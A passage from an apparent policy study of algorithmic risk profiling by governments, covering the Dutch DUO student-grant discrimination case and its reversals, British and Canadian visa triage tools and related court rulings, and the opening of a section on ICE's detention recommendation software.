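A student who disagreed could object to DUO, but only on paper, and then go to court. Bamenga and Soepboer (2024), two members of parliament, noted in *Motie van de leden Bamenga en Soepboer* that some students needed years to win their cases before the highest administrative court. They added that the Dutch equal treatment act did not cover unilateral government action, so people could not take complaints about it to the national human rights institute.

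*Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), a report by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, found that a small number of employees did the desk research, made the selection and took the decision, with little internal control. A colleague might look at a difficult case, but this was not standard procedure.

### What PwC found

In June 2023, Dutch journalists reported that 367 of the 376 students whom lawyers had represented in these cases had a migration background. The figure covered only students who had hired those lawyers, so it could not show where in the process the imbalance arose. The minister stopped the risk-based selection immediately and asked PwC to investigate.

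PwC's researchers held 52 interviews and studied about 3,500 documents. They found no risk analysis behind the profile or the rules for manual selection. Staff had built both from practical experience, and no expert had formally validated them. The researchers also could not reproduce how DUO selected students for a visit.

DUO kept no data on students' origins, so PwC compared students from neighbourhoods where many residents have a migration background with students from neighbourhoods where few do. It applied the "80% rule", which American government agencies have used since 1978 to detect biased selection. The test divides the majority's chance of selection by the minority's, and a result below 80% indicates a disproportionate effect. For example, if staff selected 4% of the majority and 6% of the minority, the result would be 67%.

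The share of students from high-migration neighbourhoods grew at every selection step. The automated profile failed the 80% test only in some years, and the manual selection was the main problem. About 69% of the students DUO selected had not misused the grant. That percentage stayed fairly constant over the years, yet nobody changed the method.

A neighbourhood is a rough proxy for a person's background, and PwC called the bias plausible, not certain. It had more definite evidence of warnings. In February 2010, the steering group developing the checks knew that the checks mostly picked out vocational students with non-Dutch-sounding surnames. A handover document that June listed the apparent link between misuse and minority groups as a risk, but the next version omitted the passage. In 2013, DUO staff noted "a certain prejudice" in the outside inspectors' reports. DUO later relaxed its policy,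 but PwC found no action to correct the bias in the selection.

### Did the criteria predict misuse?

To find out whether the profile worked, Algorithm Audit used two random samples that DUO had drawn, of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017. Neither the formula nor staff had influenced the selection. Inspectors found misuse by about 14 students (3.6%) in the first sample and about 11 (3.8%) in the second. Among students selected through the normal process, the rate was 38.9% in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019.

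The best argument for DUO's method is that random checks in 2014 would have troubled about 27 honest students for every one who broke the rules, whereas the normal process troubled fewer than two. But the comparison covers the formula and the manual selection together, so it does not show that each criterion helped.

Two of the three criteria, age and education, had little support. Age had no statistically significant link with misuse in either sample, and education had one in 2014 but not in 2017. Distance had more support, but only for certain bands, such as under one kilometre. The samples contained so few cases of misuse that they could easily have missed a modest effect, so they don't prove that age and education were useless. Still, DUO had treated students differently by age and education for more than a decade without good evidence for doing so.

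The study also found that staff gave distance extra weight. Students whose recorded distance from their parents was zero had a risk score 3.7 times the average, but their chance of a home visit was 8.3 times the average. For those living up to one kilometre away, the figures were 3.0 and 6.8. The likely cause was that the work instructions told staff to look at distance, which the formula had already counted.

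### Manual selection made the imbalance larger

The first two studies lacked data on the students' own backgrounds. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied this data in May 2024 as group totals drawn from more than 300,000 grant recipients. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used it to follow students through the process. The table shows the share of students with a non-European migration background (the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe). The 39% in the first row is calculated from the study's other figures.

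| Stage | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All recipients of the grant | 22.0% of 248,650 | about 39% of 50,230 |
| Rated high risk by the formula | 36.0% of 42,800 | 37.7% of 14,850 |
| Visited after manual selection | 63.2% of 2,810 | 69.1% of 740 |
| Visited, no misuse found | 45.5% of 1,570 | 59.1% of 410 |
| Visited, misuse found | 86.3% of 1,240 | 75.8% of 330 |
| Students who objected that year | 85.2% of 1,290 | 79.3% of 280 |

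The formula did not use students' origin, but two of its criteria were closely related to it. In 2014, students with a non-European background made up 63.3% of those in the lowest levels of vocational education and 13.2% of those at research universities. They were also far more common among students living near their parents. The formula gave fewer points to older students, many of whom had this background, but the effect was too small to offset the other two criteria. Overall, the formula was twice as likely to rate students with a non-European background high risk as students of Dutch origin. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government later said that using education as a risk indicator calls for great restraint for this reason.

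In 2014, staff selection increased the disparity that a defender of human review would expect it to reduce. Students with a non-European background made up 36.0% of the high-risk group but 63.2% of the students whom inspectors visited. Within the high-risk group, staff selected about 11.5% of students with a non-European background and about 2.3% of all other students. The study put the ratio of selection rates at 5.5 when the comparison was with students of Dutch origin alone.

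In 2019, the manual step accounted for even more of the imbalance. The high-risk group contained a slightly smaller share of students with a non-European background than the whole population, partly because the formula had put many of them in the "unknown" category. After staff made their selection, the share was 69.1%.

The study found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, though it did not investigate how the imbalance arose at this step. A plausible cause is the work instructions, which excluded shared student houses. According to PwC, students without a migration background are heavily overrepresented in such houses. An official who followed this rule conscientiously could therefore still shift the checks towards students with a migration background, so the instructions were in effect a second, manual filter that nobody had tested.

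The Dutch childcare benefits scandal suggests that telling reviewers how a filter works may not be enough to prevent this. In that scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The authority's risk model treated lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor and sent the highest-scoring applications to officials. The officials were not told why an application had been flagged, so they could hardly object to the use of nationality. DUO's three criteria, by contrast, had been public since 2012, and its staff still made the imbalance larger. Loof (2024), in *‘Toeslagenschandaal’ en ‘DUO-debacle’*, compares the two affairs in terms of direct and indirect discrimination, a distinction that helps explain why DUO missed the problem. After the childcare scandal, the agency checked in 2019 whether its model discriminated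 directly and correctly concluded that it did not. It apparently did not check for indirect discrimination, which would have required data on the results for different groups.

### The visits and the objections

The share of students with a non-European background rose again after the home visits. In 2014, they made up 63.2% of the students visited and 86.3% of those DUO found to have misused the grant. The table implies that DUO found misuse by about 60% of the visited students with a non-European background and 17% of the other visited students. In 2019, the figures were roughly half and a third.

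Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings mainly to excessive checking of this group. This can explain why inspectors found more cases among these students, but not why a larger share of the visits ended in a finding. Perhaps misuse was more common among the students selected, or staff had better grounds for suspicion in those cases. The inspectors may also have judged similar homes differently, a possibility that the 2013 remark about prejudice makes hard to dismiss. Algorithm Audit acknowledges that its data cannot show whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often, because the selection was biased and the random samples were too small to compare groups.

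DUO's case is therefore harder than the invented example of Groups A and B, where the hit rates were equal, because DUO could argue that its targeting was accurate. PwC found no disproportionate effect at this stage, but it compared neighbourhoods, which may have hidden a difference between individuals. The ministry later said the distortion seemed to extend to the home visits.

Students with a non-European background also made up 79% to 85% of those who objected in the four years studied. DUO upheld objections equally often regardless of the student's origin, so the study found no bias in the objection procedure itself. But upholding the same proportion of objections from every group leaves the same imbalance among those who lose as among those who objected.

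Objections also did little to expose how DUO selected students for checks. Students who objected usually wanted to show that they lived at the address, and DUO could decide that fairly without asking why it had chosen to visit. When DUO searched eleven years of objections and appeals by hand in 2023, it found only two that raised profiling or the selection method. The paper files made such patterns hard to spot.

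### The Overijssel ruling

On 29 October 2024, the district court of Overijssel ruled on an appeal by one of the students. According to the education minister's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van OCW, 2024), the court held that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully because the selection process was indirectly discriminatory. DUO could not use that evidence and had no other, so the court annulled the decision.

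The argument, together with the minister's own legal analysis in the letter, depends on five premises:

1. The selection put students with a migration background at a particular disadvantage.
2. DUO had no objective justification for this.
3. The home visit took place because of the selection.
4. The breach was serious enough to exclude the evidence, and not merely to criticise the agency.
5. Nothing else supported the decision.

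The follow-up study makes the first premise hard to dispute. On justification, the minister conceded that DUO had not based the selection on validated research and had never properly evaluated or corrected it. According to the technology magazine Computable, the Dutch data protection authority agreed that the criteria had no objective justification and found that using the algorithm was unlawful. DUO could not have shown that age or education was a suitable criterion, or that it needed instructions that counted distance twice, by replying that its visits found misuse more often among students with a migration background.

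The link between selection and visit is clear for anyone staff picked from the ranked list. It would not exist for a student in one of the random samples, so not every home visit is unlawful on this argument.

The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. Dutch administrative courts do not exclude evidence just because an authority obtained it unlawfully. They exclude it only if the authority acted so far outside what people may expect of a proper government that using the evidence would be unacceptable. The minister expected judges to find that this test was met, based on the case law of the Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest court for student finance, because the prohibition of discrimination is a fundamental right. A judge could have disagreed on the grounds that the visit itself was fair, the inspector's report was accurate, and a public apology was a better response to a fault in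 the selection. DUO would then have been free to keep using the results of a discriminatory selection.

The last premise is about the facts of each file. DUO could not check years later where a student had lived, and the minister said DUO had no other evidence in these cases. If a student had admitted the misuse in an unrelated letter, the result might have been different.

A home visit meets only some of the conditions for repairing an earlier fault. It is a fresh inquiry that can clear the student, as 1,570 of the 2,810 visits in the 2014 figures did, but it does not examine why DUO selected that student. The court treated the selection as part of how DUO obtained its evidence, so even an accurate report of the visit could not make up for discriminatory selection.

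### Ten thousand reversals

Two weeks after the ruling, the minister decided to reverse every fine and recovery that DUO had imposed between 2012 and June 2023 as a result of the risk-based selection. The decision covered about 10,000 students, including those who had never objected and those who had lost in court, whose cases would normally have stayed closed. Students who had lost the larger grant but stayed registered at the address they had given would receive it after all.

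The minister set aside €61 million, with just over €47 million for the students (about €4,700 each on average) and €14 million for carrying out the reversals. The alternative was to wait for the courts to rule on about 80 pending cases, which the minister expected DUO to lose. According to the letter, acting first would also be cheaper than handling thousands of separate requests. DUO withdrew its decisions in the pending cases, which left fewer opportunities for a higher court to test the reasoning in the Overijssel judgment.

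The reversals have been slow. Ministerie van OCW's progress report *Stand van de Uitvoering* (June 2026) says that DUO had analysed the roughly 10,000 files and had been making the first repayments since September 2025, starting with the simplest cases. Some former students were in arrears on their student loans or had already won part of their objection, and DUO lacked current contact details for others. The ministry did not say how many students had been repaid. It expects to finish the reversals in 2028.

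In April 2026, the government also accepted liability for damages. A second letter, Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), says that the decisions broke data protection law and the prohibition of discrimination, and that the home visits violated students' privacy. The government will offer €2,000 plus interest to each of the roughly 10,000 students who were fined or ordered to repay money. Students can ask for an individual assessment instead. The government expects the scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to run until 2030.

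The government will offer €500 each to another 12,000 or so students whom inspectors visited but who received no sanction. Like the honest claimants in Group A, they had no decision for a court to annul, so they will receive compensation only because the government chose to include them. Up to 4,000 people whom inspectors visited during the 2009 to 2012 pilots can also apply, but they have to come forward themselves because DUO has no precise record of who they are.

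### Students who did break the rules

Some of the 10,000 students were living with their parents and took money they had no right to. They will get back that money and any fine, and will be offered damages. In April 2026, member of parliament Boomsma called it unjust to reward people for fraud (*Motie van het lid Boomsma*, 2026). Boomsma accepted that discrimination is impermissible and that people DUO wrongly accused deserve compensation, but wanted the government to offer damages only to those people.

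In its 2024 letter, the government calls it socially undesirable that deliberate abusers will benefit. But it argues that DUO may sanction a student only if it can prove misuse with evidence it may lawfully use, and DUO has none. This argument also rules out a compromise in which DUO would cancel the fines but keep the money it reclaimed, since both depend on the same home visit.

The selection affected which students were caught, so it made a difference even though, as DUO could also argue, a student who was breaking the rules had no right to the money anyway. At the rate found in the 2014 random sample, 2,810 random visits would have uncovered about 100 cases of misuse instead of 1,240. More than nine in ten of the students caught that year would probably have escaped under random checks. Nobody can say how many would have escaped under a lawful risk profile, which might have found many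 of the same people.

Excluding the evidence also gives sanctioned students a reason to challenge the selection in court, even if some of them do not deserve the money. Otherwise, almost nobody could have challenged it effectively, as with Groups A and B.

This reasoning is weaker for students of Dutch origin. About 170 of the 1,240 students found to have misused the grant in 2014 had no non-European background, and most of them had probably not suffered discrimination based on origin. They also benefit, because the minister considered the legal consequences of the breach to be the same in all cases. DUO had selected them using the same untested formula and instructions, and had no better evidence against them. Their claim rests more on careless administration than on discrimination.

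Boomsma's objection is stronger against the damages than against the reversals. A court can refuse to uphold a fine without deciding that the student deserves another €2,000. The government answers that the state is liable for harm from an unlawful decision whatever the student did, although past conduct may count in an individual assessment. Boomsma's proposal would be hard to carry out because DUO would have to separate the wrongly accused from the rest, and it could do so only by relying on the home visits again or by asking people to prove where they were living up to fourteen years ago.

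### What replaced the risk profile

Since June 2023, DUO has chosen students for checks at random, and it now announces home visits by letter. It has also tested a check without a visit, in which randomly selected students send in a document such as a rental contract. Most did, and DUO plans to make this a permanent first check, with a visit only if doubts remain.

Random checks are fair to every group, but they find little misuse for the effort they take. The ministry therefore wants a new risk-based model that is effective and does not discriminate, even indirectly. In June 2026, however, a state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services and named DUO as an example, according to an article in the Dutch university magazine Advalvas, *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026).

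The old checks have made a new model harder to build. The ministry says it does not have enough clean, reliable data to validate one. Records from 2012 to 2023 mostly cover students selected by the formula and the instructions, so a model trained on them could learn the same selection pattern. Random checks provide better data, but slowly. At a misuse rate of about 3.7%, DUO would have to check some 2,700 students to find 100 who broke the rules, and even 100 might be too few to compare the groups reliably.

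## Sorting visa applications before an officer sees them: Britain and Canada

DUO's staff could see which students the formula had rated high risk, and their own choices increased the imbalance. British visa officers also used to see a software rating for each application they decided. Canada's immigration department also uses software to sort visitor visa applications, but it says it doesn't show officers the result.

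### Britain's red, amber and green ratings

From at least 2015, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gave every entry visa application a red, amber or green risk rating, according to Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020). An algorithm called the streaming tool produced the rating, and an official then decided whether to grant the visa. Computer Weekly (2020) reports that the Home Office automatically assigned people a risk score using their nationality.

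The colour affected how quickly and closely officials examined an application, with red applications taking longer and receiving more scrutiny. Personnel Today's *Home Office scraps racist immigration algorithm* reports that campaigners told the High Court the algorithm created three channels, including a "fast lane".

Britain's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration found that officers granted nearly all applications rated green but only about half of those rated red. The inspector warned that the rating could become the decision in practice, and that officers could be subject to confirmation bias, looking for evidence that supports what they already believe.

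The gap in refusals does not prove that the colour influenced the officers. If the tool worked, the red group would contain more weak applications, and careful officers would refuse more of them. The Home Office could have tested for this influence by showing officers the same files under different colours, or with no colour.

Extra scrutiny can also make a nationality look riskier than it is. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and a perfect check would refuse 100 from each. Officers check the first group quickly and find 30 of those 100, but check the second group thoroughly and find 90. The refusal rates are 3% and 9%, so anyone who updates the ratings from these figures will conclude that the second country is three times as risky. Campaigners argued that the streaming tool had this kind of feedback loop.

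### A challenge to the tool itself

In June 2020, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, brought a judicial review with Foxglove, a legal non-profit. It argued that the tool was discriminatory under the Equality Act 2010 and irrational under common law, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020). Monckton Chambers, whose barristers acted for JCWI, reports in *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) that JCWI also argued that the Home Office promoted confirmation bias by encouraging officials to rely on the rating in their substantive decisions. If so, the officials were a poor check on the tool.

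The use of nationality alone might not have decided the case, because British equality law lets ministers authorise some differences in treatment by nationality in immigration control. A judge would probably have had to look at how the Home Office chose the nationalities and what ministers had authorised.

No judge decided that question. On 3 August 2020, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would suspend the tool from 7 August "pending a redesign of the process", during which it would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality. The department did not accept JCWI's allegations, but it promised to carry out and disclose equality and data protection assessments for any new system, and planned to finish the redesign by 30 October.

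The withdrawal therefore leaves open whether a court would have accepted that an official's decision cured the defects in the rating. But it had a much wider effect than one applicant's successful appeal would have had, because JCWI had challenged the tool rather than a particular refusal.

### Couples and enforcement cases

According to Legal Action Group, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, sent freedom of information requests from 2020 to 2022 to find out how the Home Office's tool for detecting sham marriages worked and what human review it involved. An equality assessment listed eight criteria, but the Home Office disclosed only two of them, the age difference between the partners and their shared travel. The assessment also seemed to indicate that staff did not manually review every red case before an investigation began. A later reply, which took nearly eight months, showed that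 the tool was a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees, and that bias in the historical training data was a continuing concern.

In early 2023, the charity wrote to the Home Office as a first step towards legal action. It learned that the Home Office had changed the tool, which now used six criteria, and that manual review of every red case had been mandatory since "at least the end of 2021". Some couples may therefore have been investigated before then without anyone checking the rating.

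Another Home Office tool, IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases), recommends cases and actions to immigration enforcement staff. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about it under freedom of information law and publicised them in 2024. The documents show that officials must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. The Home Office says a caseworker considers every recommendation on its merits.

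This design makes agreement easier, because a busy official who doubts a recommendation must write an explanation to reject it but not to accept it. Smuha describes a similar requirement as a safeguard against corrupt departures from the rules, and it may well have that effect. But the records will contain reasons only for rejected recommendations, so an auditor cannot tell careful agreement from automatic acceptance. Requiring a short reason for both would remove the imbalance, though it would take officials some time.

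### How Canada sorts visitor visas

In 2018, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began using software models to sort online applications from China and India for visitor visas, officially called temporary resident visas. It added a third model for the rest of the world in January 2022, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026).

An officer normally decides both eligibility and admissibility. Eligibility is about whether the person meets the conditions for a visit, including whether they will leave Canada on time. Admissibility covers security and criminal checks. The software can approve eligibility but cannot refuse it, and it cannot decide admissibility.

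Tao (2025), in *Fair Process*, gives the most detailed account of the sorting. Tao is an immigration lawyer who has also given evidence for applicants in court, and the thesis relies partly on documents obtained under access to information law. First, rules written by officers take certain applications out of the automated process. The model then sorts the others into three tiers:

- **Tier 1** contains routine applications, which the software finds eligible. An officer still checks admissibility and makes the final decision.
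- **Tier 2** contains applications that fit neither of the other tiers. An officer assesses both eligibility and admissibility.
- **Tier 3** also goes to an officer for both assessments. In the model for China, IRCC built this tier around a 40% refusal rate.

An application might count as routine if, for example, Canada has approved the applicant for a visit in the past ten years. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports an 87% reduction in the time taken to assess eligibility for routine files. The officer who checks admissibility can overturn the software's finding of eligibility.

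Some of the rules come from machine learning. A program searches past applications for facts that separate approvals from refusals. It arranges them in a decision tree, a series of either/or questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a final group. Each application ends up in only one group. The model for China had five rules for identifying Tier 1 and 159 for the other tiers. IRCC reviews the rules before using them, and the system cannot create new ones by itself.

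IRCC says it sorts applications by complexity, but the 40% figure suggests that Tier 3 was at least partly a prediction of refusal. The two are different, since a complicated application can still be strong. If the department uses past refusals to decide which files are "complex", it may also pass on past unfairness. According to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, a parliamentary committee concluded in 2022 that racial bias was a factor in low approval rates for study permits among French-speaking Africans. That finding concerned a different permit, and nobody has independently examined whether the newer triage system produces similar differences.

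The quality check is a strength. The threshold for Tier 1 is an approval rate of 99%, and IRCC sends 10% of these files for full manual review. If officers refused 10 of 1,000 sampled files, the department could estimate that they would also have refused about 90 of the 9,000 it did not sample. Few of the other agencies described so far can measure so directly what their filter let through. A related tool for work permits uses a random sample partly to keep officers from relying too much on automation, according to IRCC's *Peer review of the International Experience Canada work permit eligibility model*.

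The sample cannot reveal the opposite mistake, in which the software sends a straightforward application to a slower tier. An officer still decides these applications, but the applicants may wait longer. To find such cases, IRCC would have to look for approved files in Tiers 2 and 3 that closely resemble those in Tier 1.

### What the assessment and the peer review covered

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that gives a system an impact level from 1 to 4. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the assessment of the visitor visa system and a peer review by the federal National Research Council with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

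The assessment put the system at level 2 (moderate and reversible effects). It rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms even lower, as "little to no impact", because the software only sorts applications or approves eligibility. Only nine of the 65 questions about risk asked for a long written answer. The document mentions bias testing, audit trails and records of overrides, but repeatedly says that much of this material is not public.

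The Council's peer reviewers praised the decision tree for its transparency and supported retraining the model every three months. They also suggested trying more complex methods, such as random forests, but IRCC kept the decision trees because they were easier to explain. This was a sensible choice for a public body, but the public benefits only indirectly because IRCC keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud.

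However, the reviewers mainly assessed the modelling rather than how officers make decisions, and they did so in 2018, four years before there was a model for the rest of the world. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), the public record for the system, acknowledges that the review does not cover everything in the directive, which took effect in 2019. The review is good evidence that the early modelling was sound, but it cannot show that the present system treats applicants fairly.

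Das and colleagues found that applicants tried to work out the criteria from one another's results. One person asked why a friend had been refused a transit visa for lack of money when the friend reported having C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. Another had applied for visas so that her parents could support her during pregnancy. Others compared waiting times or asked whether having an American visa would speed up processing.

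These posts show that a delay can matter a great deal even when the final decision is reversible. They are much weaker evidence of how the triage works. Only about 5% of the roughly 3,200 posts belonged to topics specific to visitor visas, and the researchers did not treat the discussions as representative. Applicants who suspected that nationality affected the sorting had no way to find out. Automation may also affect waiting times less than people might expect. Tao cites a 2023 federal audit of applications from spouses living in Canada, which seemed to show only a minor difference between automated and manual eligibility checks.

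### What officers can work out for themselves

According to the impact assessment, Canadian officers do not know the rules for triage or automatic approval and do not receive the system's analysis. This protects them from anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or judgment one sees. They should have to form an opinion from the application itself, whereas a British officer who opened a red file had already received a warning.

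Tao points out a gap in this protection. Since the software has already approved eligibility for Tier 1, an officer asked to assess eligibility can infer that the file is probably in Tier 2 or 3. The quality sample makes this inference less certain, because it mixes some Tier 1 files into the same work. Officers who don't work out the tier may still grow suspicious of the files they get, as Daly warned, because they no longer see most of the simple ones.

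Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a visa and 800 of them deserve one. The software marks 400 applicants as eligible, and 396 of those (99%) do deserve a visa.

| | Found eligible by software | Sent to officers for an eligibility check | All applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Deserve approval | 396 | 404 | 800 |
| Deserve refusal | 4 | 196 | 200 |
| Share that deserve refusal | 1% | about 33% | 20% |

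Before automation, the officers would have found grounds for refusal in one application in five. Now they find them in one in three, although the applicants as a whole have not changed. If that makes the officers stricter, an officer could refuse a borderline applicant whom they would once have approved, even if no score appears on the screen.

IRCC seems aware of the problem. It trains officers that the lack of automatic approval does not mean they should refuse an application. A similar tool sorts applications to extend a visit, and IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* says that officers still approve most of the non-routine ones. That is somewhat reassuring, but officers would also approve most applications in the example, where 404 of the 600 applicants deserve approval. IRCC would need to know whether officers judge the same file more harshly when it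 arrives among weaker ones.

### Why "an officer decided" usually succeeds

Most of the Canadian court cases about immigration software concern a different tool, Chinook, which IRCC introduced in 2018. It displays information from the department's case management system in a spreadsheet and offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal that they can edit. IRCC says Chinook uses no AI and does not make or recommend decisions.

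The leading case is the Federal Court's *Haghshenas v. The Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023). Majid Haghshenas, a 33-year-old Iranian, wanted a work permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators. An officer at the Canadian embassy in Ankara refused his application. The officer wrote that the business plan projected first-year profits of over $540,000 without evidence of any clients, and made no allowance for a suitable warehouse. Haghshenas argued that the decision was based on AI in the form of Chinook, and that nobody had explained how the software affected results.

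Justice Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but held that this was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision. The court had to decide whether the procedure was fair and the decision reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used", and any other approach would "elevate process over substance".

The answer worked for three reasons. The officer had given specific criticisms that the judge could assess. Canadian law requires only a low level of procedural fairness for work permits, because foreigners have no unqualified right to enter the country. And Haghshenas could not connect the software to any particular mistake. Tao doubts whether Chinook was used in the case.

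Other applicants have failed for lack of evidence. In *Raja* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that Chinook had made the assessment unfair, but he could not show that it had caused the officer to miss anything important. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* reports that the challenge in *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024) also failed because the concerns about AI were speculative.

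"An officer decided" is a reasonable answer to the claim that a machine made the decision. Canada's immigration statute also allows automated systems to make decisions, so an argument about unauthorised delegation would have been difficult. But the answer does not show that the software had no influence. The vice president in *Staub* was also a human decision-maker, and the US Supreme Court still asked what part the biased report had played. The EU's Court of Justice likewise considered how strongly lenders relied on SCHUFA's score. Justice Brown's approach leaves little room to examine the software's influence unless it produces a visible fault in the decision.

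### When it fails

Applicants have done better by attacking the reasons for a refusal. Karas and Asadi (2026) discuss three such cases in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes on a study permit consisted largely of standard phrases that seemed to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond said that standard language is not always improper, but he set the refusal aside because the reasoning was illogical. In *Khosravi* (2023), the same judge found that the officer had not properly considered the applicant's study plan. He warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer only a truncated view of the application.

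In *Mehrara* (2024), an officer refused a study permit and a related visitor visa, partly because the proposed course did not seem to make sense for someone who already ran a business. The applicants had supplied detailed evidence on this point, and Justice Battista set the refusals aside because the officer had not explained why it was unconvincing.

An officer had decided each of the three cases, but that could not make up for poor reasons. The applicants would presumably have won even if the officers had written the same reasons by hand. The judges did not need to decide whether the software had caused the errors, and they did not do so.

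Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the applicants in *Mehrara* also asked for the officer's working notes, the Chinook spreadsheet and the risk indicators, which are warnings that the tool can display. Justice Battista held that IRCC did not have to produce any of them. The notes were only evidence of the officer's thinking, and apart from the notes and risk indicators, the spreadsheet merely rearranged information from the main system. But he cautioned that systematically deleting material generated by Chinook was not best practice.

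His reasoning about the risk indicators is the most relevant to hidden scores. Another IRCC tool searches past cases of confirmed fraud for patterns, which the department uses to pick out applications for further checks. IRCC says it does not share the results directly with the officers who make decisions. Justice Battista thought the applicants had raised legitimate concerns about this tool in general. But the file showed no warning, and the officer testified that she did not know what the risk indicators were, so he concluded that they had played no part in her decision.

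That was a fair conclusion about her thinking, but it would not settle whether a pattern in the data had affected how an application reached an officer or what checks it received beforehand. If courts generally treat an officer's ignorance as proof that a filter had no influence, withholding the score will protect the officer from bias but also keep the filter from being scrutinized.

Even an applicant who wins in court may gain little, because the court usually sends the case back for another decision. One lawyer told CJME, a Canadian radio station, that after a court overturned an Afghan client's refusal, the second decision copied the first one's reasons, including the error, so the client had to return to court. Lawyers blame automation for a rise in immigration cases, but an IRCC official disputes this and cites several causes, including more applications than the government has places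 for.

Recent commentary suggests that the law has changed little since *Haghshenas*. In *AI and accountability*, a survey published in July 2026, Karas writes that broad attacks on automation have generally failed and that challenges to specific faults in an officer's reasoning have done better. He adds that applicants must show how the technology affected their case, but often cannot get the information they need to do so.

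### Does hiding the score remove the filter's influence?

Hiding the score removes one kind of influence, because officers cannot defer to a rating they never see. They also do not have to justify disagreeing with it, as staff who use IPIC do. Hiding the score makes the quality sample more trustworthy too. If officers knew the software had already approved a file, they might look less hard for reasons to refuse it, and the tool would seem more accurate than it was.

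The routing stays in place, however. Two people with equally thin evidence about their plans to return home may get different treatment because only one fits a Tier 1 rule. That person never has to persuade an officer of eligibility, unless the officer who checks admissibility reopens the question. The other does, and may receive a refusal that is reasonable when a court reads it by itself. Under *Haghshenas*, that applicant has no grounds for complaint, and the one who fits the rule has no reason to complain. As Daly notes, there is nothing to review when technology produces only positive decisions.

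An officer who knows nothing about the triage cannot correct it. The EU's Court of Justice expects officials who screen airline passengers to withhold a match if they have reason to believe the processing was discriminatory. Canadian visa officers could hardly do this, because they don't know the triage rules or the result. Someone else at IRCC has to look for unequal routing across thousands of files.

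Applicants know even less. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that there is no formal way to challenge a triage classification. The records applicants can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a role. In a trial that began in July 2025, IRCC sends officers' decision notes with refusal letters, which should help people understand the stated reasons. But Tao found that these notes do not mention Chinook or include other processing notes.

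The same ignorance makes it hard to test what happens during the review. Another lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary residence application. If that is right, many officers can hardly be reading long supporting documents. But courts presume that an officer has considered all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise, and in *Mehrara* the judge dismissed the applicants' estimate of how long the officer had spent as based on untested assumptions.

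IRCC could keep the score from officers but record the tier and the time spent on each file, then disclose the tier to the applicant and the court after the officer has decided. The department would object that fraudsters could compare their results and work out the rules. That concern is reasonable for the detailed criteria but weaker for yearly figures on tiers, waiting times and refusals by nationality.

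The department could also measure the effect of routing directly. It could take 1,000 applications near the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3 and assign them to the two tiers at random, without telling the officers. If officers refused 20% of the files sent through Tier 2 and 30% of those sent through Tier 3, the route would explain the difference, apart from chance. That result would show that a filter's rating can affect officers' decisions even when they don't see it.

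## A recommendation tool that could not recommend release: US immigration detention

Canada's immigration department hides its software's rating from visa officers, but US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shows its software's recommendation to the officers who decide whether to detain someone. Those officers must say whether they agree with it. ICE has rewritten the software many times, and from 5 June 2017 the software could no longer recommend release for anyone. Because the change was sudden, a researcher could compare officers' decisions just before and just after it.

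### What the tool weighed

When ICE arrests someone it wants to deport, it must decide whether to hold that person until an immigration court rules. Congress requires detention for some people, such as those with certain criminal convictions. For many others, section 236(a) of the Immigration and Nationality Act lets ICE choose between detention, release on a bond of at least $1,500, and release on conditions. To be released, the person must satisfy the officer that they are not dangerous and will probably attend their hearings. Anyone detained under this section can ask an immigration judge for bond, but may wait weeks or months for a proper hearing.

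ICE launched the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide in January 2013. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, describe its four parts. An officer records any special vulnerability, such as pregnancy or serious mental illness, and checks whether the law requires detention. The software then scores the danger to the public, mostly from criminal records, and the risk of flight, originally from facts such as family ties, a stable address and length of residence. It rates each risk low, medium or high and uses the two ratings to make one of four recommendations: detain without bond, detain but allow bond, release, or leave the choice to a supervisor.

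An officer who disagrees with the tool's recommendation has to give reasons, and a supervisor makes the final decision. This is formally stronger review than most filters receive, because two people consider each case, the process includes an interview, and the supervisor can choose any outcome the law allows. But both reviewers answer to the agency that sets the tool's rules, unlike the independent panel that heard AM's school appeal.

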